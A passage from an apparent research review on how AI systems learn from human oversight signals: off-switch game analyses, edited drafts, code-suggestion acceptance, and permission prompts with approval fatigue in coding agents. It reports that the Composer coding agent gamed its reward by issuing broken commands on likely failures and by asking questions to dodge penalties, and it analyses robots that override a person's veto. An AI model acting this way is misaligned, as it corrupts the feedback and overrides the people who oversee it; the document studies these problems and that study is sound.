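| --- | --- | --- |
| Always correctly | 6 | Always |
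| Wrongly with probability e, in both directions | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
| Vetoes by habit a share h of the time, otherwise correctly | 6(1 − h) | h is below two thirds |
| Approves by habit a share h of the time, otherwise correctly | 6 − 4h | h is below 1 (equal at 1) |

The general rule follows from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who allow separate error rates for good and bad actions. (One term in their main theorem has a slip, which the proof corrects.) Waiting beats acting if

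P(bad) × P(veto if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(veto if good) × average benefit

The left side is the harm that vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit they block. A habitual vetoer prevents all the harm, worth 4, but blocks 6h of benefit. A habitual approver prevents less harm but never blocks a good action, so waiting for that person cannot be worse than acting.

A habit does no damage here if it leads to what the robot would have done without waiting. If the action is good with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, acting yields −2, so the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. Habitual vetoes then do no damage, but waiting for a habitual approver yields 4 − 6h, which is worse than switching off once h exceeds two thirds.

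The click-through doctors in the first section dismissed 80% of warnings unread and made some mistakes with the rest. In the original example, waiting for someone like this is worth about 1.04, roughly half as much as acting without asking.

Questions also take up people's time. The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine shares a person's reward function but has to learn what it is. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug or touching each cushion, and is so annoying that it is practically useless. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, waiting for someone who approves by habit 80% of the time yields 1.8, slightly less than acting. Waiting may lower the payoff further when several machines compete, because another machine might act first. *The Multi-Agent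 Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether machines that would each defer on their own still defer as a group.

### Confidence and stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case of a noisily rational person. They assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and variance σ² (sigma squared). The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

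σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(reversal)

Responsiveness is how steeply the probability of approval rises with U, averaged over the robot's belief. A reversal is a decision against the robot's own best guess, such as a veto when μ is positive. The first term is the gain from the connection between reversals and U, and the second is the loss reversals would cause if they were random. A robot that is nearly certain has a small σ², so a noisy person's veto has negative value to it. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

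With equal gains and losses, as in the worked example, a robot that assigns probability p to the action being good should wait for the person only if the person's error rate e is below the robot's own, 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the robot should not wait for a person who errs 2% of the time.

Higher stakes make a noisily rational person more reliable, but not someone who responds without reading. Raising the action's worth from ±10 to ±1,000 leaves the threshold for a habitual vetoer at two thirds, and h falls only if people pay more attention when more is at stake.

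Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Excess uncertainty made it wait more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A robot with no uncertainty at all is worse. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons, then decided whether to wait for approval of a new option. Robots that kept a probability distribution over the person's tastes sometimes waited, but those that kept only a single best estimate never did.

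### Following orders or inferring preferences

A robot that has received many orders can use the earlier ones to judge the latest. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's reward function from all the orders so far and takes the action that estimate ranks highest.

Suppose someone always prefers tea to coffee but asks for the wrong one 30% of the time, independently on each occasion. An obedient robot brings the right drink 70% of the time. A robot that looks at the last eleven orders and brings the drink named most often is right 92% of the time.

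Milli and colleagues prove that if a learning robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible learning robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person is rational. As orders accumulate, the learning robot comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person is noisier, but takes longer to reach.

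The gain comes from averaging out independent errors. If the tea drinker asks for coffee out of habit on most days, the learning robot will bring coffee even when the person remembers to ask for tea.

The learner can also fail because its model lacks a feature. Suppose the person wants coffee in the morning and tea for the rest of the day. A robot with no feature for the time of day will treat the morning orders as mistakes and bring tea. Milli and colleagues give a starker example with three options, each with two features, whose values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights ranks the middle option first, so the robot will never carry out an order for it, however often the person repeats it.

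They simulated these errors with ten possible actions and a person who cared about ten features. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still outperformed the obedient robot. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it is less likely to treat the order as a mistake.

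Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. In the robot-arm experiments, however, an extra feature could supply a false explanation for a movement. False explanations soon failed in Milli and colleagues' simulations because the features varied independently from one order to the next. In a real kitchen, the laptop and the cup may stand side by side every day, so a false explanation could persist.

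The method of estimation matters too. A *maximum likelihood* robot picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable, without using any prior belief about the weights. It obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It also behaves the same if its designers assume the wrong β, because a wrong β rescales all the weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically best robot has neither guarantee, since it weighs the orders against its prior. (The robots that never waited in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues also used a single estimate. They used it to decide whether to ask, whereas this robot uses it to interpret an order it has already received.)

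Milli and colleagues use the result about first orders to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed if it had received no other order. If its model is adequate, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the test. But the test detects only large gaps in the features. When a robot with nine features chooses among ten actions, almost any action it is ordered to take will be the best one under some set of weights, so the robot will pass even though a tenth feature is missing.

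### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation. In the paper's main example, an assistant has code that will delete files on a user's computer. The user knows which operating system version is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

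| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the user can then tell from being asked that the code is the newer one. So always asking is not necessarily best, even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals.

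Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision. When neither does, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. If the user sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

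If the assistant in this example always asks, a learner can infer from a veto that the user has version 1.0. It should not conclude that the code was bad, because half of the vetoes stop code that would have worked.

### Obeying a veto and learning from it

Whether a machine should obey a veto now is a separate question from what it should conclude about the person's wishes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which the answers conflict. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking yields 40.5 if her answer is always correct. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

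Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice refuses. A refusal is 49 times as likely if she dislikes the hotel as if she likes it, so the probability that she dislikes it rises from 10% to 84%. But the booking is worth 45 on average if she likes the hotel and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is still about +2.8. A robot that maximises expected reward would therefore book the hotel even after concluding that Alice probably doesn't want it. Neth points out that this makes deferring different from gathering information, because a robot that only gathers information can ignore the refusal.

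A machine can also obey a veto from which it learns almost nothing. Alert software lets a doctor dismiss any ordinary warning, even where dismissals are nearly uninformative. A robot arm can yield to a push that none of its features represent, without changing its weights.

A robot has good reason to obey even weak vetoes while learning little from them. In the worked example, the robot loses 10 by obeying one mistaken veto. If it also concludes that the person dislikes such actions, it loses another 10 each time a good one comes up. Ignoring a correct veto can be worse than either, because some actions are irreversible. Neth borrows the example of a robot that is confident in its plan to stop climate change, though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

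The robot's calculation also depends on its prior beliefs, which may be wrong. Neth argues that once people can err, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably as hard as specifying the reward function correctly, the task the game seemed to spare them. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a related objection, that the robot may lose its incentive to obey if its model of the reward contains errors. Carey argues for studying systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works.

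Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the method ranks goals in strict order of priority and does not require the robot to be uncertain about what people want.

A robot that always obeys would still wrongly shut off when the toddler in the car presses the switch. Designers can prevent this by controlling who can reach the switch, so the robot doesn't have to judge each press. They cannot so easily prevent a competent adult from pressing it by mistake, and would have to accept those errors.

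The replies available to a person also affect how well a robot can tell the two questions apart. In an example from *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad action, and the person can refuse only by telling it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but it stays on to propose the other one, which could earn up to 99 over the remaining rounds. If the person can also reply "wait", they can reject the action without ending the game. An order to shut off then means that the person wants the robot to stop altogether, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

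## Editing a language model's draft: which changes count

Unlike a veto, an edit to a language model's draft of an email, a summary or a piece of code shows what the person wanted instead. The software can store both versions, and the pairs make cheap training data because people edit drafts for their own purposes. An edit can also be more precise than a push on a robot arm, since a writer can change one word without altering the rest. But the writer may have liked, tolerated or never read the words they left unchanged.

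### Learning from partial improvements

A learner does not need the user to produce the best possible text. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that presents its best guess, y, in each round and receives a somewhat better version, ȳ, from the user. They call this *coactive learning*. The user's utility function, U, does the same job as a reward function, and y* is the version with the highest utility. Feedback is *α-informative* if

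U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

The left side is the improvement the user made, and the brackets contain the largest improvement possible. α (alpha) is the share of the possible improvement that the user can usually achieve. The slack, ξ (xi), is how far a particular edit falls short of that share. Suppose a draft is worth 40, the best version is worth 100, and α is 0.5. An edit that raises the value to 70 has no slack, an unedited draft has a slack of 30, and an edit that lowers the value to 35 has a slack of 35.

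The system scores each version with a weighted sum of its features, φ, and changes the weights, w, after every edit:

w_new = w_old + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

The *preference perceptron* moves the weights toward the user's version. The update for pushes on a robot arm is a special case of this rule. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the rule to whole robot paths.

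After T rounds, the average regret, or utility lost per round, has an upper limit:

average regret ≤ (average slack) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. The term with √T halves when the number of rounds quadruples, but the slack term stays unless people's edits get better. The system does not need to know α. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

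The proof works because users cannot keep making large improvements. Each update adds at most 4R² to the squared length of the learned weights, because the system had ranked its own version at least as high as the user's. So after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T. The user's total improvement equals the dot product of the learned and true weights, so it cannot exceed 2R√T × ‖w*‖. If every edit achieves at least a fraction α of the possible improvement, the total loss is at most this bound divided by α.

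The bound also shows that a user's tolerance for flaws can leave a lasting loss, while inattention slows learning without causing lasting error. If a user leaves a draft alone whenever it is within g of the best version, the slack in those rounds is at most αg. The slack term is then at most g, and so is the long-run loss. If a user sends a share h of drafts unread, whatever their quality, those drafts come back unchanged, so ȳ equals y and the weights don't change. The average improvement shrinks to a share (1 − h)α of what was possible, but a version of the theorem still applies because it requires the condition to hold only on average. At h = 0.8, the system needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

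These results hold only if people's edits are usually improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this using the web searches of 16 students, treating a click as a small correction to the order of the results. Human assessors judged that moving the clicked results to the top improved the order for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points to another assumption, that the system already has every feature the user cares about.

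### One edited email

Suppose an assistant drafts this email for a user called Dana:

> Dear Mrs Petersen, I hope you are well. Thank you for sending the March invoice. Jon Smith will pay it by Friday. Please let me know if you have any questions.

Dana sends this version:

> Hi Mrs Petersen, Thank you for sending the March invoice. John Smith will pay it by Friday.

The assistant may need the corrected name again next month, but the name is a fact about this case and belongs in an address book rather than in a description of how Dana likes to write. If the assistant's notes didn't contain the right spelling, training on the final text could even teach it to supply details it has no source for.

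Dana's change from "Dear" to "Hi" is harder to interpret. She may prefer "Hi" in general, she may know Mrs Petersen well, or she may have just typed "Hi" in another message. Suppose someone who generally prefers "Hi" would change "Dear" 80% of the time, and anyone else would do so 10% of the time, so the change is eight times as likely from someone with the preference. If 20% of users have it, the learner should now be 67% sure that Dana does, and 94% sure if she makes the same change for an unrelated recipient. Seeing the change in another email to Mrs Petersen would be less useful, because Dana may prefer "Hi" only for her.

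Dana also removed two sentences. She may want shorter emails, dislike stock phrases, or have good reason not to invite questions from Mrs Petersen. Her edits to later drafts could help separate these explanations. If she keeps a long paragraph of useful detail, for example, she probably objects to stock phrases and not to length. Real edits are just as ambiguous. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician cut a reply about a patient's knee and elbow pain from 103 words to 59. The cut could reflect the physician's style or this patient's needs.

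One solution is to sort changes by type. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that prompts a language model to summarise edits to an email's format and style, and to ignore edits to content such as dates. The summary also records the circumstances, for instance that the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first writing to Jack about his available dates. The assistant can then consider whether the situation is similar when it writes a later draft.

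Ignoring content would work for Dana's email, but it would discard most of what some users change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to notes drafted from recordings of patient visits. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%, while only 7.2% concerned politeness or how certain the note sounded. (The coding scheme had no category for shortening or reordering, which the researchers also observed, so the share for style is probably too low.)

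Some of these factual edits also reflect lasting preferences. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". The clinician probably wants doses in milligrams for every patient, even though the number itself applies only to this one.

### Turning edits into a written preference

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a general framework for learning from edits, and CIPHER, an early method that puts the user's preferences into words. For each new task, CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks, and a language model merges their stored preferences into a single description, such as "bullet points, brief". The assistant writes its draft to fit that description. If the user changes little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new task. Otherwise, the language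 model infers what preference would best explain the edit, and CIPHER stores that instead. The user can read and correct these descriptions, and the model needs no retraining.

Gao and colleagues measure the size of an edit by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They count in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Counted in words, Dana's edit has a distance of 16, with 14 from the deleted sentences, one from the greeting and one from the name. A system that minimises this distance gains much more by learning to leave out polite phrases than by getting people's names right.

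In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the user and was given a hidden preference for each type of document, such as emojis in summaries of research papers. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the total edit cost from 48,269 to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. With an assistant that was given the preferences, the totals were 6,573 and 1,851. Two methods that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, so the type of document being edited mattered in this test.

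Simulated users may be easier to learn from than people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of the experiment with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. With the simulated user, two learning methods needed only one edit to beat a baseline that did not learn. With people, the method that gave the model examples of past edits did not improve results significantly. The method that kept a written list of preferences did better over time, but the eight people who used it mostly deleted sentences, and the researchers suspected fatigue.

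People also made different edits than GPT-4o did. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did. From the human edits, the system correctly inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the summaries' length, and its later summaries were no shorter.

The experiment was small. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou removed 18 for working implausibly fast and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. These are reasonable ways to find people who take a task seriously, but a deployed assistant also has to learn from users who rush or leave a draft unchanged.

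### What people leave in

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so a learning system should compare the size of an edit with that person's usual editing.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether light editing means a draft is good. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. These figures imply that around six physicians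 per faulty draft changed something but still left a problem in. So even when someone edits a draft, that is weak evidence that they approved of the parts they left unchanged.

People may also read and accept a draft that differs from what they would have written. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers of the AI-assisted ones as holding more extreme views (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and being more confident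 (by 7.8 points).

Most of the writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They may have accepted the exaggeration in exchange for clearer writing. In another experiment, warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to reduce objectionable distortions, users accepted the text less often. A system that learns only from acceptance would therefore be rewarded for keeping the exaggeration.

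A data set of edits also omits drafts that people discard. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. If someone ignores a bad draft and writes a reply from scratch, the log contains no edit, so the data set overrepresents drafts that were nearly right. But a discarded draft is not always a bad one, because 80% of the messages received no reply.

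### Imitate, prefer or minimise

Developers can train on a draft and its edited version in at least three ways, which Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare. They can train the model to imitate the final text. They can train it to prefer the final text to the draft, by making the final text more probable relative to the draft. Or they can train it to predict how much people will edit a draft, and then to write drafts that need little editing. Each method goes wrong in its own way:

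| Use of the pair | User stops at "good enough" | User stays close to the draft | User accepts the draft unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the final text | Copies the remaining flaws | Copies the model's own wording as if the user had chosen it | Treats the draft as an ideal answer |
| Prefer the final text | Learns the direction of the change, but nothing after editing stops | Learns little about very different versions | Learns nothing, since the texts are identical |
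| Minimise future editing | Counts tolerated flaws as free | Underestimates how much the user would have written differently | Counts the draft as a complete success |

Training the model to prefer the final text seems safest when many drafts go unread, but it has the same weakness as the all-at-once robot. The model would learn from Dana's email to favour "Hi", "John" and brevity together, with no way to tell which of them she would want next time.

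Misra and colleagues show how partial editing limits what a model can learn by imitating edited texts. Let γ be the smallest chance, across all possible drafts, that a user turns a draft into the best version. Under their assumptions, a model that perfectly imitates the edited texts may be up to 1 − γ times as far from the ideal model as the original was. At γ = 0.1, up to 90% of the distance can remain, however many edits the developers collect. If they retrain the model and gather new edits ten times, at most 35% remains (0.9 to the power of 10). Progress is guaranteed only if γ is above zero. A user who never edits a draft that is good enough violates this condition.

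They tested the theory with simulated users who either applied all of their preferences when editing or picked a few at random each time. The figures below are the amount of editing a thorough user did on the trained models' later drafts, divided by the length of the draft.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
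| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much less well for summaries when the training edits were partial. Preference training worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves, so the researchers had to trim their output. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries but not reliably for emails.

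The simulated partial editor also makes learning easier than many people would. It edits for different preferences each time, so all of them eventually appear in the data. A person who never bothers to fix a minor annoyance would produce no edits that reveal it.

The third method, minimising future editing, is especially vulnerable to inattention, and Misra and colleagues did not test it. Suppose people read 90% of short drafts and change 10 words in each one they read, but read only 20% of long drafts and change 40 words in each. Averaged over all drafts, read or not, people change 9 words per short draft and 8 per long one. The system would learn to write long drafts, even though readers change four times as many words in them.

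### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors collect simpler feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified example of its training, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

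The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Given the same number of opportunities, accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the training mostly removed unwanted suggestions.

A programmer must deliberately press a key to accept suggested code but can reject it by continuing to type. Rejection is therefore the default, whereas a programmer approving a coding agent's commands can get into the habit of saying "yes". If a programmer looks at a suggestion only a third of the time and would accept it 60% of the time when looking, the acceptance rate is 20%. The reward in the example would then suppress the suggestion, much as a filter trained on clicks hides useful alerts that doctors do not read.

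Timing strongly affects acceptance. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that uses typing speed, movement between files and editing activity, but not the code itself. With the filter, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while requests to the model fell by 35%. If every request had produced one suggestion, removing 35% of them could have raised the rate to at most 28.3%, even if programmers would have rejected all the suggestions removed. Something else must have contributed; perhaps programmers paid more attention when interrupted less. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that accepted suggestions tended to follow longer gaps since the previous one.

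*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a paper on another coding assistant, separates several responses that a simple count would merge. It distinguishes suggestions that programmers explicitly dismiss from those they ignore. It also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, which helps to identify code that a programmer accepted only to look at it. Many bugs still take longer than five minutes to appear.

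In one randomised experiment, Copilot's developers kept the model the same but stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. As with the catheter alert in Singapore, people had often been dismissing something they had already passed over. The developers train the model with a reward from a language model that grades each suggestion, so dismissals do not directly determine what it learns.

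Cursor's developers train on users' responses, including for Composer, a coding agent that makes larger changes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Composer found ways to avoid bad feedback. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward.

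## Permission prompts in coding agents: when approval is the habit

Coding agents run commands as well as write code, and a command can delete files, install software or send data to another computer. Many agents therefore ask before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this worked in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent stopped before running a command or changing a file and waited for the user's approval. The user could approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. (In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with automated checks for most subscribers.)

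A programmer who wants a coding agent to finish a task has to approve its commands, so approving becomes the habit and a refusal goes against it. Doctors, by contrast, dismiss alerts to finish an order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Programmers may approve a command without reading the prompt, so an approval is only weak evidence that they wanted the action.

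### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show how many people approve prompts without reading them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The agent can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans. Someone who approves plans without reading them never rejects one, so at most 61% of plans were approved unread. For commands, the same reasoning gives a weaker limit of 97%.

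Users may care more about plans than about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A programmer can have firm views about the plan and none about the commands, so a rejected plan is probably better evidence of what the person is trying to achieve than a rejected command. Some users may reject a plan just to ask for a small change, though, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the plan was bad.

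Many users let their agents run commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without a prompt. Apparently about 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A rule that allows commands in advance covers ones the user has never seen, so it is very weak evidence of whether they would want any particular one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method products use to reduce prompts either widens what the agent can do unasked or relies on a correctly configured sandbox, an environment that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

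These rules should also lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, because they mostly remove prompts that users would have approved. Yet the approval rate Anthropic reported rose from 93% in an earlier post to 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

### The planted command

Showing people a command that no careful reader would approve measures their attention more directly, like the catch trials in the first section. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no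 harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If everyone who read the command would have refused it, about 86% of testers did not read it. The true share is probably lower, because some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger, or decided that nothing could go wrong in a test environment.

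The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing its default setting. Its post gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Anthropic attributes such lapses to *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

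Independent surveys suggest that careless approval extends beyond paid testers. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A learning system therefore can't assume that someone who reads code closely also reads permission prompts closely, and should estimate attention to each separately.

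Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results are self-reported, but they provide no evidence that awareness of the risks makes people read the prompts.

### What a refusal is worth

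The two refusal rates give a rough estimate of how strongly a user's answer indicates danger. If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, a refusal multiplies the odds that the command is dangerous by 13.6/3, or about 4.5. An approval barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 86.4/97, or about 0.89.

| Point in the session | Ordinary commands refused | Dangerous commands refused | Effect of a refusal on the odds of danger | Effect of an approval |
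| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions combined | 3% | 13.6% | × 4.5 | × 0.89 |
| Early | 3% | 17% | × 5.7 | × 0.86 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 3% | 5% | × 1.7 | × 0.98 |

This calculation assumes that testers and real users behave alike, because the 3% comes from real users and the other rates come from testers. If real users would refuse 30% of dangerous commands because their own files are at stake, a refusal would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 10. If testers refused 6% of ordinary commands, a refusal from a tester would multiply those odds by only 2.3.

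The last row also uses a 3% refusal rate for ordinary commands late in a session, but users who stop reading the prompts stop refusing ordinary commands too. If that rate fell to 1%, a late refusal would multiply the odds by 5, about as much as an early one, as the inattention model predicts.

When dangerous commands are rare, a refusal is weak evidence of danger, even if users refuse dangerous commands 4.5 times as often as ordinary ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million commands, users would refuse 136 dangerous ones, approve the other 864, and refuse about 30,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than one refusal in 200 would involve a dangerous command, so a learner that labeled every refused command dangerous would nearly always be wrong. Most refusals must have another cause, such as a command that didn't fit what the user wanted.

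### When people refuse more often

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had American adults from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

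One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused about 60% of the seven unrequested actions and 6% of the actions the task required. A refusal therefore multiplied the odds that an action was unrequested by about 10, and an approval multiplied them by 0.43. Both refusal rates come from the same people, unlike those in the estimate for Claude Code.

The experiment made refusal more likely because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily dangerous or unwanted. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post about the trip.

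Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Another group of 35 first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask me, or never allow. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of this gap arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never allow" and so saw no prompt. But even counting those automatic blocks, the second group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. (Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully random.)

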